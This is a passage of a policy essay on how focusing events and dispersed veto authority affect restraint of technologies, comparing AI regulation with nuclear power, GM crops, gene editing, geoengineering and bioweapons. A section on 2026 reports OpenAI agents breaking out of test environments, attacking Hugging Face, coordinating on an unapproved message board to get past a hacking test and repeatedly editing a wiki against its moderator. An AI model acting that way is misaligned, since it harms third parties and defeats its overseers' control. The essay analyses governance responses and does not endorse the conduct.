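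The spill was a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm or scare that moves a problem up the political agenda. If AI incidents can do the same for the problems that stalled AI bills address, the many actors who can veto restraint may delay it but not prevent it.

### Long stability and short bursts

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones called the general pattern punctuated equilibrium, meaning long periods of stable policy broken by short bursts of large change. Most of the time, a closed circle of officials, committee members and industry representatives runs policy on a subject while everyone else ignores it. The circle depends on a favorable public image of the subject and on a friendly venue, the body with authority over that subject. If critics persuade the public to see the subject differently, outsiders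 take an interest and carry the issue to other committees, agencies or courts. The added publicity spreads the new image further.

After the Second World War, most Americans saw DDT as a triumph of science, and the Department of Agriculture regulated it while also seeking larger harvests. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) helped persuade people that DDT threatened wildlife and health. In 1970 President Nixon moved pesticide regulation to the new Environmental Protection Agency, whose head banned most uses of DDT two years later.

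Jones and Baumgartner later attributed the bursts to friction. Legislators can attend to only a few problems at once, and veto points make it hard to act, so they ignore a problem until the pressure is high. Suppose a problem grows by one unit a year. A government without friction adjusts its policy by one unit every year. A government that acts only when its policy is five units behind the problem does nothing for four years, then adjusts by five units in the fifth. Both governments change policy at the same average rate, but the second government's policy usually lags behind the problem.

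The main evidence comes from budgets. If governments adjusted spending smoothly in response to many small influences, the yearly changes should roughly follow a bell curve. In 2003 Jones, Tracy Sulkin and Heather Larsen examined 15 sets of American data, including budgets, election results and stock returns. All had more tiny changes and more huge ones than a bell curve has. Most fitted a curve called the double exponential, and budgets departed even further from the bell curve.

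| Size of the change | Bell curve | Double exponential with the same spread |
|---|---|---|
| Within a quarter of a standard deviation of the average | 20% of cases | 30% of cases |
| More than four standard deviations from the average | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 290 |

The pattern was stronger in institutions where decisions take more effort, as the friction theory predicts. In 2009, a larger team found similar patterns in the budgets of many Western democracies, though sudden large changes were less common in local governments than in national ones. These studies show that large changes happen more often than one would expect, but they don't show when the next one will come or whether it will tighten or loosen a rule.

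A shock can make large policy changes possible even with many veto players, because it can change all their preferences at once. Tsebelis expects many veto players to allow only small changes, but he holds their preferences fixed.

### Which disasters lead to laws

In the late 1970s, John Kingdon conducted 247 interviews about health and transportation policy with officials, lobbyists and experts in Washington. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he described three streams that run mostly independently. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often for years before anyone wants them. The politics stream includes elections, the public mood and pressure from organized groups. A large change becomes likely when the three meet in what he called a policy window, and someone has to be ready to connect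 an existing proposal to the new problem before the window closes. Kingdon thought a focusing event seldom makes a large change likely by itself. It usually strengthens a worry people already had, or gains force because similar events follow it.

Thomas Birkland tested the idea on several kinds of disaster in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or suggests greater harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at about the same time. He found that earthquakes did more than hurricanes to advance policies for preventing damage, because an organized community of scientists and engineers had earthquake proposals ready. After hurricanes, Congress mostly discussed relief.

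A terrible event can also raise support for a bill, but not by enough to get it past the veto points. In December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Four months later a bill to extend background checks for gun buyers won 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. After another school massacre, in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, Congress passed a milder gun law within about a month.

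### What an event does in veto player terms

Suppose the law is at 2 on the earlier strictness scale, and governments at 1, 3, 6 and 8 must all consent to any change. The table shows how an event might affect what they can agree on.

| Effect of the event | What can pass |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing |
| The government at 8 now wants 10 | Nothing |
| The government at 1 now wants 4 | Anything between 2 and 4 |
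| Everyone learns that the law really works like a law at 0 | Anything between 0 and 2 |
| The government at 3 gains the power to decide alone | Whatever it likes, so 3 |

An event can lead to strict rules only if it persuades the least willing actor whose agreement is needed. Further alarming people who already wanted such rules does not change policy.

In the fourth row, no player's ideal policy has changed, but the players have discovered that policy drift or a mistaken belief about safeguards had left them with less protection than they thought. Even then, the strongest law they can agree on is slightly weaker than the one they thought they had.

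The last row describes the DDT case, in which one official could act without Congress. A change of venue like this is the quickest way around vetoes, but the result depends on what the new decision-maker wants.

### The AI incidents of 2026

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive did not think OpenAI had intended any harm.

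The scale of the attack on Hugging Face became clear only on August 26, when OpenAI published a technical report and METR, a research institute that evaluates AI, published an independent review. METR found that roughly 700 agents had taken part over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved, looking for ways past a common test of hacking ability. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

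Other cases followed. On September 7, Townsend's *OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had made 15,000 to 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months, and kept posting while its moderator tried to remove their work. Later that month, researchers linked OpenAI's agents to more attacks (Deutscher, *Researchers link more cyberattacks to OpenAI agent swarm*, 2026).

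The biggest rise in public attention came after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X on September 8 that he was leaving Anthropic over its development practices (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon gave up his equity to leave and blamed competition, telling Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that a lab under pressure to race has "to cut corners". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Several other current and former employees of the two companies spoke publicly that week.

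These events fit Birkland's definition only partly. The intrusion was sudden, but the public did not learn its cause for five days or its scale for six weeks. It hurt a technology company and its users rather than a town, and nobody died. Coxon's resignation was very visible but was a warning rather than a harm. Kingdon's account fits better, since the resignation gave dramatic meaning to incidents people had already heard about. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #81*, also credit the company chiefs' calls for a slowdown with keeping attention high. But attention is easier to raise than support for a particular law, and someone can be very worried about AI without wanting Congress to license it.

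### What changed in Congress

The events revived existing proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked Senate leaders for a vote on their 2025 bill for federal evaluation of AI systems. They argued that the agent incidents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, promoted a shutdown bill he had written with the Republican Nathaniel Moran, and privately suggested a bipartisan House committee on AI. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, lists these efforts and points out that most cooperation between the parties now follows a crisis. In 2021 and 2022, after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol, Congress passed large bipartisan laws on infrastructure and semiconductors, as well as the gun law.

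Advocates also moved quickly. On September 16, twenty organizations and five individuals wrote to Senate leaders that the incidents and whistleblower accounts required a strong response. In the letter, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), they asked for binding standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations and a federal minimum that states could exceed. Organized groups were attaching proposals they already had to a new problem, much as Kingdon would expect.

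Congress still did not vote. The House left for a six-week recess until after the election, and its Speaker, Mike Johnson, warned against smothering American innovation. On September 14 President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". The Senate's main bipartisan talks had stalled by September 29, three weeks after Coxon's post, and Mark Warner's own bill failed that day. Warner had told the Associated Press, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment", according to Stanciuc.

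In the table's terms, the events mostly moved people who already wanted rules, along with some Republicans, but not the Speaker or the president. It is early to call this a failure, because by December 5 fewer than five months had passed since Hugging Face's disclosure, and the Oil Pollution Act passed seventeen months after the spill that prompted it. But anyone could see that spill's damage on television, while the summer's AI incidents left little visible damage.

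### The Super Intelligence Force

The White House could act without Congress, and on September 29 Trump signed a voluntary accord with the heads of leading AI companies. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A president who thinks the danger is a hoax can sign such an accord fairly comfortably, since he gives up little and can satisfy people who want something done.

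On October 4 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other members include Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

The SI Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending on February 12, 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the members commissioned a report on risks and did not discuss new laws or rules. They also told companies that they would not tolerate late incident reports. Their first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

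Its legal basis is thin. A president can tell officials to meet, coordinate and negotiate, but a charter cannot give them any power over private companies that Congress has not granted. The executive order of September 29 was about replacing the term "artificial intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which suggests that it is not legally binding.

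The accord originally had no dates. On December 3 Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed that by December 31 they would form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. They also promised to announce by then how they would introduce technical controls, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will only "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by that date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline to finish, so a company can meet its hiring commitment by signing a contract on December 31.

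A promise with a date is still easier to check than one without. The Federal Trade Commission can also sue a company that misleads customers about its practices, so a company that publicly claims to comply but does nothing takes some legal risk.

### How far the White House decides on releases

The administration began controlling new models before the summer's incidents. In April 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was very good at finding software flaws that hackers could exploit. Officials became much more concerned, although nobody had yet been hurt. A company's description of its model's abilities may therefore be enough to act as a focusing event.

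| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| Early June | Trump orders a voluntary government review of up to 30 days before release |
| Mid-June | The administration bars foreign nationals from using Anthropic's new Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic takes both offline |
| June 26 | The government lets a small group use Mythos 5 but not Fable 5; OpenAI limits its new model to about 20 approved customers |
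| July | Officials reportedly start choosing which companies get early access to new models |
| August | The administration completes its review framework, which exempts American open-weight models |

Most of this is voluntary on paper. The June order gave the government no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Yet the Commerce Department effectively banned two models that same month (O'Brien, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*, 2026). The ban's focus on foreign nationals suggests that it relied on export control law, an old statute that gives the department wide powers and exempts most of its decisions from ordinary judicial review. If so, the administration used a law that Congress had written for another purpose, under which almost no one else could block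 its decision.

The threat of another ban makes the voluntary review hard to refuse. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that industry executives thought it risky to skip, especially if someone raised safety concerns afterward. In July a White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases, but CNBC's sources said it was dictating who got access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, described this as a shift of power from the companies to the government. By October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, though the administration had not published the framework and outsiders did not know which models it covered.

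The default for the most capable closed American models has moved some way toward waiting for permission. This counts against premise 2, but only for release, because a company can keep training a stronger model while it waits. Developers of American open-weight models do not have to wait. The review also looks mainly at hacking ability, so a model that was dangerous in another way might pass quickly.

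### How easily executive action comes undone

A president can drop these restrictions as easily as impose them, as with the export controls on chips. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 operations and to share safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, less than fifteen months later. The government partly lifted the ban on Mythos 5 after only two weeks.

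Congress can hardly reverse an executive action that the president supports, because he can veto the law needed to do so. This protects loose policies as well as strict ones. If Trump told the Commerce Department to let every AI model through, Congress would have just as much trouble stopping him.

Sudden restrictions also damage trust. Lori Trahan objected that officials were choosing customers company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. People who would accept a licensing law may oppose one that lets a president punish a company he dislikes, and Anthropic was already fighting the administration in court. OpenAI went along with the June restrictions but said they should not become the long-term default.

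The accord may make a law less likely by giving Congress a reason to wait. It could instead become the basis for a law, because companies that have already hired auditors would lose less if auditors were required. The White House has considered making the commitments binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If the commitments were written into statute, they would no longer depend on one person's continued support.

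### When a warning does not help

A serious AI incident could prompt legislation, but it could also be one from which people cannot recover. Suppose, for illustration, that each serious incident has a 10% chance of being unrecoverable and that legislators act only after three. The chance that people can recover from all three is 0.9^3, or about 73%. A legislature with more friction needs more incidents before it acts, which raises the risk that one of them will be unrecoverable. This problem is worse for AI than for oil spills, because Congress can still legislate after a terrible spill.

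An event can also persuade people to speed up. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States responded by spending far more on missiles, space and science. Trump called the success of DeepSeek's model in January 2025 a wake-up call for American industry to compete harder, and his "hoax" post claimed that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. People can draw opposite lessons even from the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company used AI to detect the attack and to reconstruct it from more than 17,000 recorded events. Someone could reasonably conclude that the world needs better defensive AI soon, and therefore more development.

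Even a law or agreement meant to restrain may be designed to prevent a repeat of the last accident. After TWA Flight 800 exploded near New York in 1996, the government spent heavily on detecting bombs in luggage. Investigators eventually blamed a fuel tank, and the hijackers of September 11, 2001 carried knives rather than bombs. Similarly, the controls that AI companies promised in December are meant to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened over the summer. They would do little to stop a model from helping someone make a biological weapon. The SI Force's planned risk report does cover biosecurity, so its later proposals may be broader.

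Finally, attention fades. In 1972, the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public becomes alarmed about a problem, realizes how much it would have to give up to solve it, and then gets bored. Baumgartner and Jones are less pessimistic, because a burst of attention can create an institution that keeps working after the public loses interest, as the Environmental Protection Agency has. By that standard, the attention in 2026 has so far produced little at the federal level, since a task force and a voluntary accord could disappear without a vote.

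But Kingdon's policy windows also open on a schedule, with elections and new Congresses. The new Congress starts in January 2027, and the SI Force's 120 days end a few weeks later. If another serious incident happened then, the new Democratic leaders would probably be more willing to hold a vote than Republican leaders were in September, though the filibuster and the president's veto would remain.

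## Dispersed authority and restraint in other technologies

Dispersed authority can either hinder or help restraint. Bills can be blocked at many points in Congress, which has mostly left AI developers free to continue. But in the 1970s, a similar spread of authority helped halt the growth of American nuclear power, while France, where a few officials could decide, kept building.

### Nuclear power in the United States and France

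American utilities ordered 231 nuclear plants through 1974, only 15 more by 1977, and none for the rest of the century. Between 1970 and 1989 they canceled 134, more than half of all they had ordered. France canceled two and eventually got over 75% of its electricity from nuclear power. *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries* (Delmas and Heiman, 2001) attributes much of the difference to who could obstruct a plant.

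In both countries, nobody could build a reactor without a license. American opponents could intervene at six or more formal points during licensing and construction, then sue if the regulator ignored them. Lawsuits against the federal nuclear regulator rose from 15 in 1975 to 83 in 1982. The regulator responded with more rules, which gave opponents more grounds to sue. About half the states claimed some authority over where reactors could be built, and six adopted moratoria.

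Opponents could stop a project by delaying it, because delay was expensive. Between 1974 and 1984, the average delay was about 34 months longer for American plants than for French ones. If a utility had borrowed $1 billion at 10% interest, 34 months of delay would have added about $310 million to its debt. A count of veto players misses people who cannot refuse a project but can slow it until investors give up.

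According to AI Impacts' *Nuclear power*, the French government announced its main plan for building nuclear plants without any debate in parliament. The public had one hearing, about the site, and it usually took place before the state utility had applied for a license, so the utility could consider several sites and choose the one with the least resistance. Public support for nuclear power fell from 74% in 1974 to 47% in 1978, and one person died in a protest at Creys-Malville in 1977, but the government never rejected a license application. Lower courts suspended two construction permits, and the country's highest administrative court restored both within six months.

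The United States had the same constitution in 1966 and 1967, when utilities ordered 50 nuclear plants. A single joint committee of Congress then oversaw the industry, and few people opposed nuclear power. By 1977 more than a dozen committees had some authority over it. Divided authority had arguably protected the industry until opponents organized, because it made favorable laws hard to repeal.

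A simpler explanation for the American decline is that reactors cost too much. The New Atlantis' *A Nuclear Renaissance?* reports that orders to the two largest manufacturers fell from 115 in 1970–74 to 13 in 1975–78, once utilities learned that construction was costing more than twice as much as predicted. Delmas and Heiman accept that costs and weak demand for electricity contributed, but argue that delays and new rules helped raise costs. Orders collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, so the accident cannot be the main cause. Most of the lawsuits also came after orders had collapsed, so they explain the delays and cancellations better than the lack of new orders.

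French reactors eventually became expensive despite concentrated authority. The reactor that France began designing for Flamanville in 2004 was supposed to take 54 months and cost €3.2 billion. By late 2025 it had taken 17 years and cost more than €23 billion, according to ITIF's *French Lessons* (2025). The French government could also stop a project quickly. In 1997 a new prime minister, Lionel Jospin, announced the closure of Superphénix, the reactor at Creys-Malville that the protesters had failed to stop twenty years earlier.

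### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Farmers in the European Union may not plant a genetically modified crop until the EU authorizes it. The Commission proposes a decision and the member states vote on it, but under the present rules they have almost never reached a qualified majority for or against. Without one, the decision goes back to the Commission.

In February 2014, 19 of the 28 EU governments opposed an insect-resistant maize called 1507, five supported it and four abstained. The 19 had too few votes to reject it. The European Commission could then have approved the maize, whose maker had applied in 2001, but did not.

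The Commission has used the same power to approve dozens of modified crops for import, mostly as animal feed. Votes on both imports and cultivation were deadlocked, so the outcome depended on what the Commission was willing to do. European livestock farmers depend on imported soy, while hardly anyone in Europe depends on growing modified maize.

As a result, EU farmers commercially grow only one genetically modified crop, a maize approved in 1998, nearly all of it in Spain and Portugal. It covers well under 100,000 hectares, compared with about 200 million hectares of modified crops worldwide. In 2015 the EU also let each country ban cultivation on its own territory. Within months, 17 countries and parts of two others did so.

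Dispersed authority therefore restrained planting very effectively in Europe but did nothing to stop it in Brazil or the United States. An opponent worried mainly about European fields would have most of what they wanted. Similar restraint would be much less useful against AI, because people in Germany can use a model that a company trained in Texas.

### One scientist and three children

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the next year. Most scientists in the field thought this was far too early. The organizers of an international summit had called it irresponsible in 2015, and Chinese guidelines from 2003 prohibited it.

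He Jiankui was able to get around the approval required for his embryo-editing experiment. The guidelines carried no criminal penalty, and a Chinese court later found that he had forged the ethics approval. He needed only a small team, a fertility clinic and willing couples. His case is close to the unilateralist's curse. Several American scientists knew of his plans and some advised against them, but none had the power to stop him, and none made the plans public.

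In December 2019 the court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. Through 2025, nobody else was known to have repeated the experiment. The restraint survived his defection, probably because he gained so little that others had no reason to follow. A company that defected from a pause on AI might gain a great deal, and its rivals would have to decide whether to accept that.

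### Balloons full of sulfur

Weitzman worried that a single country might impose solar geoengineering on the rest. Make Sunsets, a small American company, has already started without waiting for any country. In 2022 it released balloons of sulfur dioxide in Mexico and began selling "cooling credits". After more launches in 2023, the Mexican government said it would ban the practice, and the company moved to Nevada and California. Its latest known launches were in February 2026, according to Poulin's *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer*.

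Its founder, Luke Iseman, said in Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission to try to fix it". In most of the United States he does not need permission. Federal law requires him only to report to the government at least ten days beforehand, although a few states, including Tennessee and Florida, have banned geoengineering. In July 2025 the US Environmental Protection Agency was still working out whether it had the authority to stop the launches or would need a new law, according to EPA's *Government Action*.

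Make Sunsets showed that one actor can proceed alone, but it released too little sulfur dioxide to affect the climate. It had released about 0.1 tons by May 2025, whereas the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo released around 15 million tons and cooled the Earth by about half a degree Celsius. The company had only 13 months of cash left in December 2026, according to *What happened to Make Sunsets?* (Kloosterman, 2026).

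Horton, Smith and Keith (2025), in *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, estimate that cooling the planet noticeably would cost tens of billions of dollars a year. They conclude that only the United States and China could do it over other countries' objections (see also the Salata Institute's *New paper*). Unlike a released AI model, geoengineering has to be renewed, because its effect wears off in a year or two. Whoever wanted it would have to keep flying planes for decades while others tried to stop them.

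A better-funded company, Stardust Solutions, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles. AEI's *The promise of geoengineering* quotes an estimate of $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. At that rate, $75 million would pay for one degree of cooling for about a day and a half. Stardust says it is not deploying anything and wants governments as customers (Young, 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). It published its own safety principles in April 2026 (Hiar, 2026, *Solar geoengineering startup sets its own rules*).

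Local opposition has stopped some of the most open and cautious research. Harvard scientists spent nine years planning to release a small amount of chalk from a balloon. They canceled a test flight over Sweden after Indigenous and environmental groups objected, and abandoned the project in 2024. That May, the city council of Alameda, California, voted unanimously to halt an experiment that sprayed salt water to brighten clouds. Stardust appears to have carried out outdoor tests without disclosing when or where, according to SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments*. Physics Today's *The urgent need for research governance of solar geoengineering* describes the same pattern, in which publicly visible experiments meet strong resistance while similar work proceeds out of public view.

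A drawback of relying on scattered local vetoes is that they work best against people who announce what they are doing, who may also be the most careful. The informal taboo on the subject of climate intervention is also weakening. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a summit on it in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026), though they remained divided over who should govern climate intervention.

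### Two governments and biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program, which had begun during the Second World War. He did not need a vote in Congress or an agreement with the Soviet Union. His military chiefs wanted to keep the option of using such weapons, and he overruled them. By 1973 the military had destroyed its stocks. (The CIA secretly kept a small amount of shellfish toxin, which came to light in 1975.)

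The United States gave up fairly little by renouncing biological weapons, because it already had nuclear weapons. The biologist Matthew Meselson had also argued that it was not in the country's interest to develop a cheap weapon of mass destruction that poorer countries could copy. This was unilateral restraint by a leader, and it lasted even though its main rival did not reciprocate.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, along with the United States and Britain. The treaty banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. Within about two years, Soviet leaders secretly set up a new weapons program, using a civilian organization called Biopreparat as cover. The program eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

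In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned much more about the Soviet biological weapons program when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in it, defected in 1989. In 1992 Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program had violated the Biological Weapons Convention.

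Authority over both programs was concentrated, so one leader could end the American program and a handful could expand the Soviet one. Because few people could veto a change, each country could make a large one, as Tsebelis would expect, but this did not determine the direction of the change. An independent Soviet legislature or court might have exposed the Soviet program, while the American program might have continued if Nixon had needed the consent of his military chiefs.

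### Which variable sorts the cases

The table puts these cases beside frontier AI. The entries are rough, and "vetoes" counts only actors who could stop someone from going ahead.

| Case | Vetoes | Default | Cost of entry | Visible to others? | Payoff for going ahead | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear power | Many | License needed | High | Yes | Moderate | Slowed |
| French nuclear power | One, in effect | License needed | High | Yes | Large | Expanded |
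| Modified crops in the EU | Several | Authorization needed | Moderate | Yes | Small | Mostly prevented |
| Gene-edited babies | None that worked | Forbidden, with weak checks | Low | No | Small | Happened |
| Small sulfur releases | Few | Mostly allowed | Low | Yes | Small | Happened |
| American biological weapons | One | Program continues | High | Partly | Small | Ended |
| Soviet biological weapons | One, in effect | Forbidden, without inspections | High | No | Large, in its leaders' view | Expanded |
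| Frontier AI | Few over training, some over release | Training allowed | High at the frontier | Data centers, but not what runs in them | Very large | Continues |

The number of vetoes alone is a poor predictor of restraint in these cases. The two nuclear programs suggest that more vetoes mean more restraint, contrary to the argument's conclusion. The two weapons programs each had a single decision-maker, but only one was restrained.

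Forbidding a technology by default helps restrain it, but is not enough by itself. Gene editing of babies and the Soviet biological weapons program were both forbidden, and outsiders could not see the violations until they were well under way. Visibility alone is not enough either, since the geoengineering company Make Sunsets advertised its launches and carried them out anyway. Licensing can also fail as a restraint when the licensor wants the program to go ahead, as in France, where the government controlled the licenses for the nuclear power program it was promoting.

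In these seven cases, outsiders restrained a determined developer only where the developer needed permission in advance, others could see if it went ahead without permission, and someone who did not share its goals could refuse or delay. American nuclear power from the 1970s and modified crops in Europe meet all three conditions. The rule does not cover Nixon's decision, because he was restraining his own government. The rule is also somewhat suspect, because it is easy to find three conditions that fit seven cases once the outcomes are known.

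Frontier AI meets these conditions only in part. No developer needs permission for a larger training run. Satellites can photograph a data center, but AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* points out that a data center training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. The White House can delay some releases, but it also wants American companies to win. A licensing law would meet the first condition, inspections would meet the second, and an independent regulator could meet the third.

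The strongest rival explanation is the size of the payoff. Where restraint succeeded, the people who held back usually had a substitute. American utilities could burn coal, European farmers could plant ordinary maize, and the American military had nuclear weapons. France, by contrast, had little oil of its own and saw no good alternative to nuclear power. If payoff matters most, AI looks harder to restrain than any of the technologies that were held back, because a company or country that gives up frontier AI has nothing comparable to use instead.

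AI Impacts gives some evidence against this explanation. It estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet no country has deployed it. But these benefits would be spread across the world, and AI Impacts doubts that any one actor could capture them. It expects AI developers to capture more of the value they create.

Cost of entry matters mainly because cheap actions are hard to detect and prevent. Frontier training is expensive, so for now it resembles building a reactor more than editing an embryo. As the cost of reaching a given capability falls, developing it becomes more like editing an embryo. *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that preventing innovation is much easier than preventing proliferation, because innovation needs capital, skilled people and stable laws, and countries that flout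 international rules seldom attract them. The Soviet program is a partial exception, since an isolated government with enough scientists did original work in secret for nearly two decades.

Restrictions on nuclear power also slowed its development. AI Impacts notes that reactors became cheaper with each doubling of capacity until around 1970. Regulation and opposition then reduced the number built, which left fewer chances to learn from building them. Limits on releasing AI models might slow AI development in a similar way, by reducing developers' revenue and experience with users. The effect would probably be weaker, because a developer can test a model and use it for research without releasing it.

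### Acting before everyone agrees

Elinor Ostrom thought having many independent authorities could be an advantage. The idea of a polycentric system came from a 1961 article by Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren on American cities with many overlapping local governments. Reformers wanted to merge these governments to make them more efficient. But when Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues studied police departments, they found that small ones often served residents at least as well as large ones.

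In 2009 she applied this to climate change. She argued that a single global treaty might take too long, and that cities, states and companies could act without waiting for one. Many of their actions bring local benefits, such as cleaner air or lower fuel bills. Different places can try different policies and learn which ones work. People who see others making an effort are also more willing to make one themselves, so early action can build the trust that a later treaty needs. She acknowledged that polluters might move to places with looser rules, and that some would free ride.

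The AI frontier, unlike carbon emissions, arguably follows Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, in which the largest single effort determines the outcome. If places that produce half the world's emissions cut theirs by 20%, the world total falls by 10%, less any emissions that move elsewhere. But if half the frontier developers stop, the frontier may be delayed by only a few months, because partial action fails when one defector is enough to cause the harm.

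This reply is right about some dangers and wrong about others. A reactor in France did not undo the safety Americans gained by canceling one, and the birth of three gene-edited children did not make it pointless to prevent a fourth. AI Impacts observes that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount people built, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. Ostrom's approach offers little protection against such a system unless local authorities control something its developer needs. But every jurisdiction that acts against fraud, unsafe products or careless handling of models reduces the harm they cause.

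Her argument about learning also still holds despite the reply, because many places can contribute tools for restraint even when restraint itself can't be built up that way. California, New York and the European Union, for example, have each tried somewhat different rules for reporting AI incidents, and a later national law or treaty can copy whichever works best.

### What seven cases can show

American nuclear power is a counterexample to the claim that dispersed authority always helps development. Seven cases are too few to establish how often it helps. Even with only two values each, five variables make 32 combinations, and these cases cover at most seven of them. The cases also aren't independent, because Soviet leaders were reacting to the United States, and opponents of nuclear power in different countries learned from each other.

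Another problem is that these cases were chosen because they point in different directions. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, although many need more research. Even a long list can mislead, because people seldom record projects that were quietly dropped, and successful secret programs may be missing too.

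Findings about nuclear power can depend heavily on which countries are compared. In *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, Kolb objects that nearly all earlier comparisons covered four countries or fewer, and repeatedly used France, Germany, Sweden and the United States. He also argues that they gave too much weight to institutions because they tended to leave out public opinion and conflict among elites. In his own comparison of 18 countries, institutions still mattered, but so did public opinion, divisions among elites and the goals of nuclear power's opponents.

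Kolb expected opponents to do better where they only had to prevent a nuclear program from starting, as in Denmark, Ireland and Norway, than where governments and utilities had already spent heavily on one. Austria was between these two situations. It had finished building a plant at Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly rejected nuclear power in a 1978 referendum and the plant never opened.
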